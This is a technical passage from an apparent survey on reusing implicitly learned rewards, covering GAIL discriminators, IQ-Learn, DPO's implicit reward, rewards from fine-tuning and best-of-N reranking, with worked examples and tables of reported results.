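$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Suppose the expert spends 30% of its time on pair A and 10% on pair B, while an early policy does the reverse. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and B a score of 0.25. Once the policy matches the expert, every pair the expert visits scores 0.5, so the final discriminator cannot rank these pairs, although the expert still chooses A three times as often as B. If the policy instead spends 45% of its time on A, the score of A falls to 0.4. The score therefore indicates whether the policy should choose a pair more or less often than it currently does.

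However, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) proved in *C-GAIL* that training with an entropy bonus does not converge to a perfect match with $D = 0.5$ when the bonus's weight $\lambda$ is above zero. At a perfect match, the discriminator's reward is the same for every action, so only the entropy bonus still affects the policy, making it more random than the expert. For a single choice that the expert makes as A 90% of the time and B 10%, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward and the bonus balance when the policy picks A 86% of the time. The discriminator then outputs 0.51 for A and 0.42 for B. This still ranks A above B, but the reward $-\log(1-D)$ at this balance equals $\lambda$ times the policy's own log-probability plus a constant, so it adds no information beyond the policy. Setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the perfect match an equilibrium again, and Ho and Ermon used zero on all but one of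 their tasks.

In practice, training also ends before the policy perfectly matches the expert, and the final discriminator can be misleading. In their 2022 work on transferable rewards, Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They separately trained a policy on the true reward and used its behaviour, from clumsy to skilled, as test data. Early discriminators recognised the clumsy behaviour as non-expert, but the final one gave it higher rewards than the skilled behaviour. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since the discriminator had long been training only against policies close to the expert. A new policy starts out clumsy, so this reward would mislead it from the beginning.

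The reward can also change while the policy is fixed. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) paused a policy's updates, continued training its discriminator, and reported high variance in the resulting rewards. The rewards from a saved discriminator may therefore depend on when it was saved.

GAIL's reward also depends on an equation, because someone must choose how to turn $D$ into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the common choice $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so the agent gains from staying active, while $\log D$ is never positive, so the agent gains from ending the episode early. In their example, the expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, while another policy returns from $s_2$ to $s_1$ once before reaching the goal. With the best discriminator between the two, $-\log(1-D)$ as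 the reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. On tasks where the agent mainly has to avoid falling over, the bias toward staying active helps, and any strictly positive reward may be enough. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that GAIL has learned a good reward.

### IQ-Learn: a reward computed from a value function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the contest between policy and discriminator by training a single function. Their *soft Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, where the return includes an entropy bonus. The method rests on a change of variables:

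1. Given $Q$, the best policy is $\pi(a\mid s) = \exp Q(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$, and the value of a state is $V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$.
2. The reward and $Q$ satisfy $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where the average runs over the next states that the dynamics produce.
3. Solving for the reward gives $r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$.
4. Putting $r_Q$ in place of $r$ in the IRL objective leaves $Q$ as the only unknown.

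The method then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] - \text{penalty}(r_Q)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and the penalty keeps the rewards from growing too large. Under fixed dynamics, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward.

An undiscounted example shows what happens when the dynamics change. At $s_0$, actions *a* and *b* both give a reward of 0. Action *a* leads to $s_1$, where the only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action *b* leads to $s_2$, where the only action gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Hence $V(s_1) = 2$, $V(s_2) = 0$, $Q(s_0,a) = 2$ and $Q(s_0,b) = 0$, and the expert picks *a* 88% of the time. The formula recovers the correct rewards at $s_0$, 2 − 2 = 0 for *a* and 0 − 0 = 0 for *b*.

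If the two actions swap effects and the formula is applied again with the same $Q$, the reward becomes 2 − 0 = 2 for *a* and 0 − 2 = −2 for *b*, although the task has not changed. Under these rewards, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth −2 + 2 = 0, so a policy trained on them still picks *a* 88% of the time, even though *b* is now better by 2 points.

Recomputing the reward in a new environment leaves the old policy optimal, whatever the dynamics are. The recomputed reward is $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state that occurs. Adding back the discounted value $\gamma V(s')$ always gives $Q(s,a)$, so $Q$ remains the correct soft Q-function for this reward. A developer who trains on it in a new environment therefore uses a lot of computation to reproduce the old policy. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which prevents straightforward use for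 reward transfer. The rewards can be good in the original environment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumper, their correlation with the true rewards was 0.99.

Even under the original dynamics, the demonstrations do not determine which $Q$ the method finds. Kang proves this by adding an arbitrary number $c(s)$ to $Q$ in each state. The policy stays the same because every action in a state gains the same amount. The reward changes by the shaping term $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$, whose average over the expert's behaviour is $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[c(s_0)]$. The starting-value term of the objective changes by the same amount with the opposite sign, so the two changes cancel. Only the penalty distinguishes between the possible rewards, and it favours small rewards, which need not be the true ones. Determining $c(s)$ requires outside information, such as the reward in each state for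 an *anchor action*, like engine replacement in the bus-maintenance model.

### Which uses each kind of coupling damages

| Coupling | Example | Uses it damages | Uses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the policy | GAIL's final discriminator | Reranking the matched policy's samples, comparing policies, filtering data, detecting failures, training a new policy from scratch | Training the original policy |
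| To the dynamics | IQ-Learn's reward | Scoring or training in a changed environment | Reranking, comparing and training in the original environment, within the limits that shaping sets |
| To the equation | $-\log(1-D)$; IQ-Learn's need for $V(s')$ | Comparing attempts of different lengths; any use where part of the equation is missing | Uses that supply the same terms under the same conventions |

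**Coupling to the policy** harms the widest range of uses, because most reuse means scoring behaviour that the current policy did not produce. Reranking the policy's own samples also fails, because they all score 0.5 when the policy matches the expert perfectly.

**Coupling to the dynamics** matters much less while the environment stays the same. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a striking example, in which the log-probability of the expert's own policy serves as a reward. From the definitions above,

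$$\log \pi_E(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

which is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential $V$. This reward therefore compares policies correctly under the dynamics it came from. The method clones the expert's policy from the demonstrations and uses the clone's log-probabilities as the initial reward. Where the demonstrations are thin, the clone's probabilities are guesses, and so is the reward. After the exchange of actions, the reward would also still favour *a*. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes the same limit for the advantage-like score of adversarial IRL.

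**Coupling to the equation** is partly a practical problem. Scoring one step with IQ-Learn requires $Q$, $V$, the discount factor and the next state, so a proposed action must be run or simulated before it can be scored. The reward's scale is also tied to a particular weight on the entropy bonus, so scale matters here much as it does under a KL penalty.

Premise 3, that reuse changes whatever the reward depends on, is therefore true of most reuse when the reward depends on the policy. It is false when the reward depends only on the dynamics and someone uses it to rerank attempts or train a second policy in the same environment.

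### Removing the dependence

Contrary to Premise 4, the dependence on the equation can largely be removed after training. For IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues suggest as future work learning a separate reward model from the trained $Q$. One would compute $r_Q(s,a)$ under the original dynamics for many states and actions and train a new network to predict it. The new network needs neither $V$ nor the next state, but its rewards may still be wrong after a change of dynamics because the choice of $c(s)$ is now part of what it learned.

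The two-action example shows both effects. The last column assumes a very light penalty on squared rewards, which selects the smallest rewards that still explain the expert's behaviour.

| | True reward | Recomputed from $Q$ after the exchange | Stored before the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, action *a* | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
| $s_0$, action *b* | 0 | −2 | −0.88 |
| $s_1$ to the end | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
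| $s_2$ to the end | 0 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Total for *a* after the exchange | 0 | 2 | −0.76 |
| Total for *b* after the exchange | 2 | 0 | −0.76 |

After the exchange, a policy trained on the stored reward is indifferent between the actions. This is better than the recomputed reward, which favours the wrong action, but a policy trained on the true reward would pick *b* 88% of the time. With other values of $c(s)$, the stored reward could be right or badly wrong. An anchor action in every state would recover the true column.

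Extracting a reward is safer where the dynamics cannot change. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses IQ-Learn's equation with deterministic transitions and no discounting, where it reduces to $r = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$. Text generation has deterministic transitions because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. GAIL does not allow a reward to be reliably extracted this way. Kang shows that matching the expert's occupancy constrains only an average of the errors in the equation linking reward and value, so a $Q$ fitted afterwards can violate the equation in individual states and give wrong rewards there.

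Training the discriminator differently can make it less dependent on the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues store the behaviour of all past policies in a replay buffer and train the discriminator to separate the whole buffer from the expert's data. They did this to reduce interactions with the environment, but it also changes what the score means. If the buffer mixes the early and final policies from the GAIL example equally, pairs A and B each make up 20% of it. The best discriminator then gives A 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 and B 0.10/0.30 = 0.33. The scores still depend on which policies filled the buffer, but they differ between A and B even though the final policy matches the expert.

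Luo and colleagues go further with their *dynamics-agnostic discriminator ensemble*, which has a separate remedy for each dependence. They address dependence on the policy by saving a copy of the discriminator every five iterations, over 500 training iterations, and averaging the rewards from all the saved copies. Early copies can distinguish clumsy behaviour from the expert's, while later copies can evaluate behaviour that is nearly expert.

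To reduce dependence on the dynamics, the method restricts what the discriminator receives. One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, so neither has enough information to predict the next state. A third network is trained to predict the next state from the two codes, and the encoders receive a penalty, with weight $\eta$, for any information in the codes that makes this prediction possible. Without information about the next state, the discriminator cannot easily build the old transitions into its score as a shaping term.

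The team learned rewards on four simulated walking and running tasks, then trained new policies under 20 random gravity levels, from about half to nearly twice Earth's. They measured *reward consistency*, the share of training updates for which the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved.

| Task | Ensemble | GAIL | GAIL with replay buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
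| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Guessing would give about 0.5. The buffer helped on three tasks and hurt on HalfCheetah, so it is not a reliable remedy. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the ensemble, because each reward is judged on the policies it trained. Agreement is easier when a policy improves steadily than when it fails to improve and successive versions differ mostly by chance. However, the returns also support the ensemble, since policies trained on its reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while the rewards from the other adversarial methods failed to train a working policy.

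Both remedies were necessary for this result. On HalfCheetah, with $\eta = 0$ the ensemble's reward could train a policy under normal gravity but not under changed gravity, and larger ensembles generally gave better results. Too large an $\eta$ also hurt, because it removed information that the reward needs. A developer therefore has to tune $\eta$, which is hard without a trusted measure of success in the new environment. Changing gravity is also a milder test than swapping the effects of actions.

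In general, coupling therefore weakens reuse rather than blocking it. It does block reuse in two cases: ranking behaviour with a GAIL discriminator that has reached a perfect match, and adapting to new dynamics with a reward recomputed from IQ-Learn's old $Q$. Elsewhere, the damage depends on the use and on how the reward was trained. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using an adversarially learned reward to choose among 16 reasoning attempts by language models beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. Random choice is a weak baseline, but a reward whose reuse was blocked would not have beaten it so regularly.

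### What coupling buys

GAIL's main advantage over older IRL is that it improves the policy and the discriminator together, instead of training a policy to completion for each candidate reward. This made imitation practical on difficult control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon's policies matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while policies trained to copy the expert's recorded actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

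*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting, which removes the RL phase from adversarial imitation. The discriminator's formula includes a learnable policy, so fitting the discriminator also produces the improved policy. This roughly halves the computation, but it leaves no separate reward to reuse.

Coupling the reward to the policy can make training more or less stable. An adversarial reward changes throughout training, and *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) notes that this can make RL methods that rely on a learned value function converge slowly or diverge. IQ-Learn couples reward and policy more tightly by computing both from one function, which removes the adversarial training that causes the instability. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn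 to place components on computer chips for this reason. In Garg and colleagues' experiments with a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the humanoid task, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on Hopper, where IQ-Learn scored 3,546 and GAIL scored 3,253.

Joint training can also save data. GAIL needs as few as 200 recorded expert steps on most of the tasks that Kostrikov and colleagues studied, but up to 25 million steps of practice. Their replay buffer cut the practice by a factor of about ten on average by letting the policy learn from old experience. The latest discriminator rescores that experience each time it is used, so the saving relies on a reward that keeps changing with the policy.

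Imitation does not always require a changing reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared seven methods on four simulated robots, with equal tuning effort for each method. Two of them, RED and DRIL, compute a fixed reward from the demonstrations before the policy starts training. RED rewards behaviour similar to the demonstrations, and DRIL rewards actions on which several cloned policies agree. Averaged over the four robots, both did about as well as GAIL and the other adversarial methods. The comparison did not include IQ-Learn, and the RL algorithm that the methods shared limited their scores. On the walking robot, even a policy trained on the true reward scored 536, about half of the demonstrators' 1,107. The scores may therefore understate the differences between the rewards.

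## Rewards hidden inside preference-tuned language models

Changing dynamics can be an obstacle to reusing an implicit reward, but the dynamics of text generation never change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common source of implicit rewards, since any language model trained with it can also score responses. How well the model scores them depends on both the equation behind DPO and what the network learns from a limited set of comparisons.

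### Inverting the closed form

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took logarithms and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, but the last term is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

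$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises the negative log of this probability over the labelled pairs. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward, so one training run produces both a policy and a scorer. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

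Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and each response consists of two tokens (the units of text that the model generates): a city name and an end marker. The probability of a response is the product of its two token probabilities.

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Ratio | Implicit reward, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
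| "Canberra" | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 3 | 0.11 |

The implicit reward is highest for "Canberra", although the trained policy is still twice as likely to answer "Sydney". The reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, so the response's log-probability under the trained policy alone cannot replace it.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO and RL on a separate reward model can give different results in such cases. If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, the optimal policy may favour it too, as in the table. But DPO's loss on the pair keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so training can go far past that optimum. The order of the two scores stays correct, which is enough for reranking, but the size of the gap becomes unreliable. When a separate reward model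 has only one label per pair, its loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so its gaps are somewhat suspect too.

### What the scorer requires

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, notes that scoring with DPO requires both the trained policy and the reference policy it was trained against. If a different reference policy gave each city a probability of 0.20, the ratios in the example would be 1.5 for "Sydney" and 0.75 for "Canberra", reversing the ranking. A developer should also save a copy of the trained policy, because further training changes the reward. The value of $\beta$ matters less because it only sets the reward's scale.

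Scoring a response also requires the probability that each model gives to every token, so a model that returns only text can't be used. The response can come from any source. Both models should split it into the same tokens, because with different tokenisers the probabilities can't be compared token by token. The tokens match automatically if the policy started as a copy of the reference policy.

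Finally, the scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses is exactly 1 for every prompt. If all responses to one prompt are equally excellent and all responses to another are equally terrible, perfect training leaves both sets of probabilities unchanged and gives every response a reward of 0, so filtering with a single cut-off can't separate them. Scores from an ordinary reward model are also ambiguous across prompts, but their levels can reflect quality, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that they often do.

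An ordinary, or *explicit*, reward model scores a response with one model and no reference policy. Its output layer, with weights $u$, computes $r(x,y) = u\cdot h(x,y)$, where the *hidden representation* $h(x,y)$ is the list of numbers the network computes from the prompt $x$ and response $y$. *DDO-RM* (2026) describes the result as a signal that developers can reuse across generated candidates. This approach requires a separate training run for the reward and usually another for the policy.

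DPO's saving would be attractive if its reward generalised as well as an explicit one, and early results for its policies were encouraging. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, against 57% for RL on an explicit reward. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and RL 26%. But a policy can write good summaries without being good at judging other models' summaries, and the team left open how DPO compares with explicit rewards on unfamiliar data.

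### The accuracy gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons and measured how often each scored the preferred answer higher. They used three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets, and tested the models trained on each dataset on five others.

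The explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on the other datasets. The implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so the team also varied one at a time. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news. They changed the responses by having two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers to the prompts of UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, and GPT-4 compared those answers. The explicit model did better under both changes.

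The gap also affected further training. In *iterative DPO*, the policy generates new answers, a reward model picks the better and worse ones, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. Lin and colleagues started with a 2-billion-parameter model that, after ordinary DPO, won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, so the implicit reward improved its own policy by only about a quarter as much.

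### Why the two kinds of reward generalise differently

The gap is surprising because the two models can share the same base network, data and loss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible causes. A common suggestion was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them.

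They proved that a policy can score answers perfectly and still rarely generate correct ones. It can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ without increasing the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. When $\delta = \beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that initially generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts could score perfectly while still generating fewer than three per billion.

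An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles supported the proof. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally hard to find. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. The implicit reward's own policy generated no valid routes.

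Two other possible causes of the differences between explicit and implicit rewards were the hidden representations of unfinished text, which only the implicit reward uses, and the reference policy. To test these, the team trained an explicit model on the average of all the representations in a response, and an implicit model without the reference term. The differences persisted with both changes, although the team checked this on only one base model.

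#### Words instead of meanings

The explanation that Razin and colleagues favour concerns what one training step does to the scores of other responses. For an explicit model with fixed representations, a step on a pair changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Representations reflect meaning to a considerable degree, so a paraphrase of the preferred response can raise the score even if the two share no words.

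For an implicit reward, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of other words that could appear in the same place, such as "certainly". So training can lower the score of an answer that expresses the right meaning in different words.

The simplest case is a one-token answer. The loss compares two log-probabilities for the same prompt, so their normalising term cancels and only the output weights of those two tokens change. If neither "certainly" nor "nope" appears in the training answers, the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero throughout training. The implicit reward is therefore exactly 50% accurate on such answers, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations differ in the right way.

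Implicit rewards can rank longer answers less accurately than chance. In a controlled test, the team trained four base models to prefer agreement with a statement, using responses such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly on new statements. When the team substituted paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only 1.9% right. An accuracy so far below 50% means that training had reversed the ranking. The exact figure probably depends on the wording, since there were only two paraphrases for each side.

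Results on realistic data were less one-sided. The team trained six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 maths comparisons from RewardMATH.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
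| Chat | Maths, RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Maths, RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The maths-trained models support the proposed mechanism best. Implicit and explicit rewards were both nearly perfect on held-out problems, but on another maths dataset the implicit reward did little better than guessing. After chat training, however, the explicit reward was close to guessing on that dataset and the implicit one was 73.7% accurate. Implicit rewards also did better on code after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues do not know why, and dependence on particular words does not obviously explain it.

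This complicates the earlier finding that explicit rewards nearly always do better on new data. Lin and colleagues focused on chat, instruction following and summaries, and left code and reasoning to later work. A developer choosing between explicit and implicit rewards therefore has to test both on the intended subject.

Another advantage of explicit rewards for RL is that they separated responses more widely on held-out chat. The average gap between the rewards of two responses was 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Small gaps slow RL down because they give the policy little indication of which responses to make more probable.

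Published models also show a gap between implicit and explicit rewards. On *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO averaged 55.4%, while two explicit Skywork reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7% and 68.0%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the developers used different training data.

### A score for every token

Unlike an ordinary explicit reward model, an implicit reward gives each token its own score, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. This *dense* reward could show where a long solution went wrong.

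The closed form determines what these scores mean. Add up the optimal policy's probabilities over all responses that begin with the partial text $p$, and compare the total with the reference policy's:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(p\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid p\big] - \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is a kind of value that measures how well the response is likely to turn out if the *reference policy* finishes it. A token's score is the change in this value, so it resembles an advantage. A promising first step can therefore get a low score if the reference policy usually fails to complete it, even if a stronger policy would succeed. Complete responses avoid this problem because nothing remains to be written.

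Token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, compared the size of DPO's token rewards at successive stages of training with their final size. The overall ranking of tokens moved closer to the final one, but the overlap between the top 20% of tokens remained limited. Using the scores to locate errors may therefore give different results at two checkpoints from the same training run.

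#### Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning

Preference data are not necessary for a dense reward. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to give high probability to the tokens of example responses, and *Beyond Imitation* proves that this is a special case of IQ-Learn. Without discounting or a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn's objective for one example response is

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0)$$

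Here the state $s_t$ is the text so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ at every step cancels the values at all later states, and the value at the end is 0. This leaves the sum of $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, where each term equals $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. Supervised fine-tuning maximises this same sum.

The fine-tuned model's log-probability is therefore a reward plus a shaping term, and the shaping term is harmless here because text has fixed dynamics. In practice, though, log-probabilities are never positive, so using them as rewards favours stopping early, as $\log D$ does in GAIL.

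The remedy is to subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a\mid s)$$

This reward has the same form as DPO's, with the half-trained model as the reference policy. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for five hours of overtime. When the researchers changed the correct "5 × 1.2" to "5 × 2.2", the reward for the wrong digit dropped, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

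The team then trained the fine-tuned model further with RL, raising or lowering each token's probability according to the sum of the rewards from that token onward. They did this for four base models, with 100,000 example responses and no new prompts. On three benchmarks, GPT-4o preferred the new models' answers to the fine-tuned models' answers in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the half-trained model to correct the log-probability, the figure was 40% to 51%, so using the uncorrected log-probability was mostly harmful.

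Giving the whole reward at the end of the response instead of token by token reduced the gains in every comparison. For Mistral-7B the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 61.0% to 46.6%, but for the other three base models it fell by less than three points. The benefit of token-level scores may therefore depend on the model.

In all these runs, the reward improved the policy it came from. Training on $\hat r$ probably pushes that policy further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning. This is useful, but improving a different policy would be stronger evidence that the reward can be reused.

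### Changing the training target

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, found that changing how developers train the log-ratio can help a great deal, which suggests that the log-ratio itself is not the main problem. They argue that existing methods train the total score of a complete response but then use the scores of its parts. A total of 1 could come from two tokens with 0.5 each or from one with 3 and another with −2. Fitting every possible response would determine each token's score, but training data contain only a few responses to each prompt.

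Their method trains the partial scores directly:

1. Sample solutions to maths and coding problems and check the final answers.
2. At every token, compute the average log-ratio of the tokens so far.
3. Push this average above a positive margin if the solution ends correctly, and below the negative of that margin if it does not.

A correct step in a failed solution gets the wrong label, but over many solutions the labels show how often a beginning leads to success. The team compared this reward with DPO's and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model. For reranking, they used the rewards to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the policy that supplied the training data. For error detection, they used ProcessBench, whose solutions have a different format, and measured F1 on locating mistaken steps.

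| Base model | Reranking accuracy: explicit | DPO | New method | Error detection F1: explicit | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

For reranking familiar kinds of solutions, DPO's reward was almost as good as the explicit one, and the new target added little. For error detection, where the parts matter and the format is new, DPO's reward was worse on three of the four base models, and the new target closed the gap. The best token weighting also depended on the task. On Qwen3-0.6B, giving later tokens more weight improved reranking on a set of maths problems from 45.2% to 46.5%, while giving earlier tokens more weight improved error detection from 39.1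 to 40.1.

The new reward also helped in RL. Adding it to answer-checking raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 14.5% to 16.3% for Qwen3-0.6B. Adding DPO's reward instead gave 34.3% and 14.0%. Gao and colleagues kept updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, because the chance of success from a given partial solution changes as the policy improves. The gains therefore support implicit rewards that are updated during training, but don't show whether frozen ones would help.

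With perfect training, the implicit reward would rank complete responses to one prompt exactly as the underlying reward does, however they are worded. The rankings that reverse under paraphrase and the accuracy gap on new data are therefore failures of generalisation, which better data or training targets may reduce. The equation imposes other limits that even perfect training would not remove. The implicit reward has no common level across prompts, it requires the matching reference policy, and its partial scores depend on how that policy continues. These limits do not affect reranking of complete responses, but they rule out a single cut-off across prompts and make it risky to grade the individual steps of a different policy.

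## Reranking samples with a reward model

*Best-of-N reranking* draws N complete responses from a policy, scores each one and returns the response with the highest score. It avoids most of the limits on learned rewards described so far because it requires only the correct order among responses to the same prompt. The actual improvement in quality depends on the errors in the scores, especially the rare large ones.

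### The procedure and its cost

Each prompt requires N generated responses and N scores. A service that receives a million prompts and uses N = 16 generates 16 million responses and discards 15 million of them. The samples are independent, so they can be generated and scored in parallel. But this computation is repeated for every prompt, whereas RL does its optimisation once, during training.

Reranking doesn't require computing gradients or changing the policy's weights, so it works with any policy that can be sampled, including a commercial model that returns only text. Developers can also switch reward models between requests or use a different one for each user.

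Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give the exact distribution of the returned response. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

The probability that best-of-N selects $y$ is the chance that all N samples score no higher than $y$, minus the chance that all of them score lower. When each individual response is improbable, a response at quantile $u$ of the scores becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as it is in a single sample. With N = 16, the highest-scoring responses become 16 times as likely, and a response with the median score becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

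The KL divergence from the original policy follows by averaging the log of this factor:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi) = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

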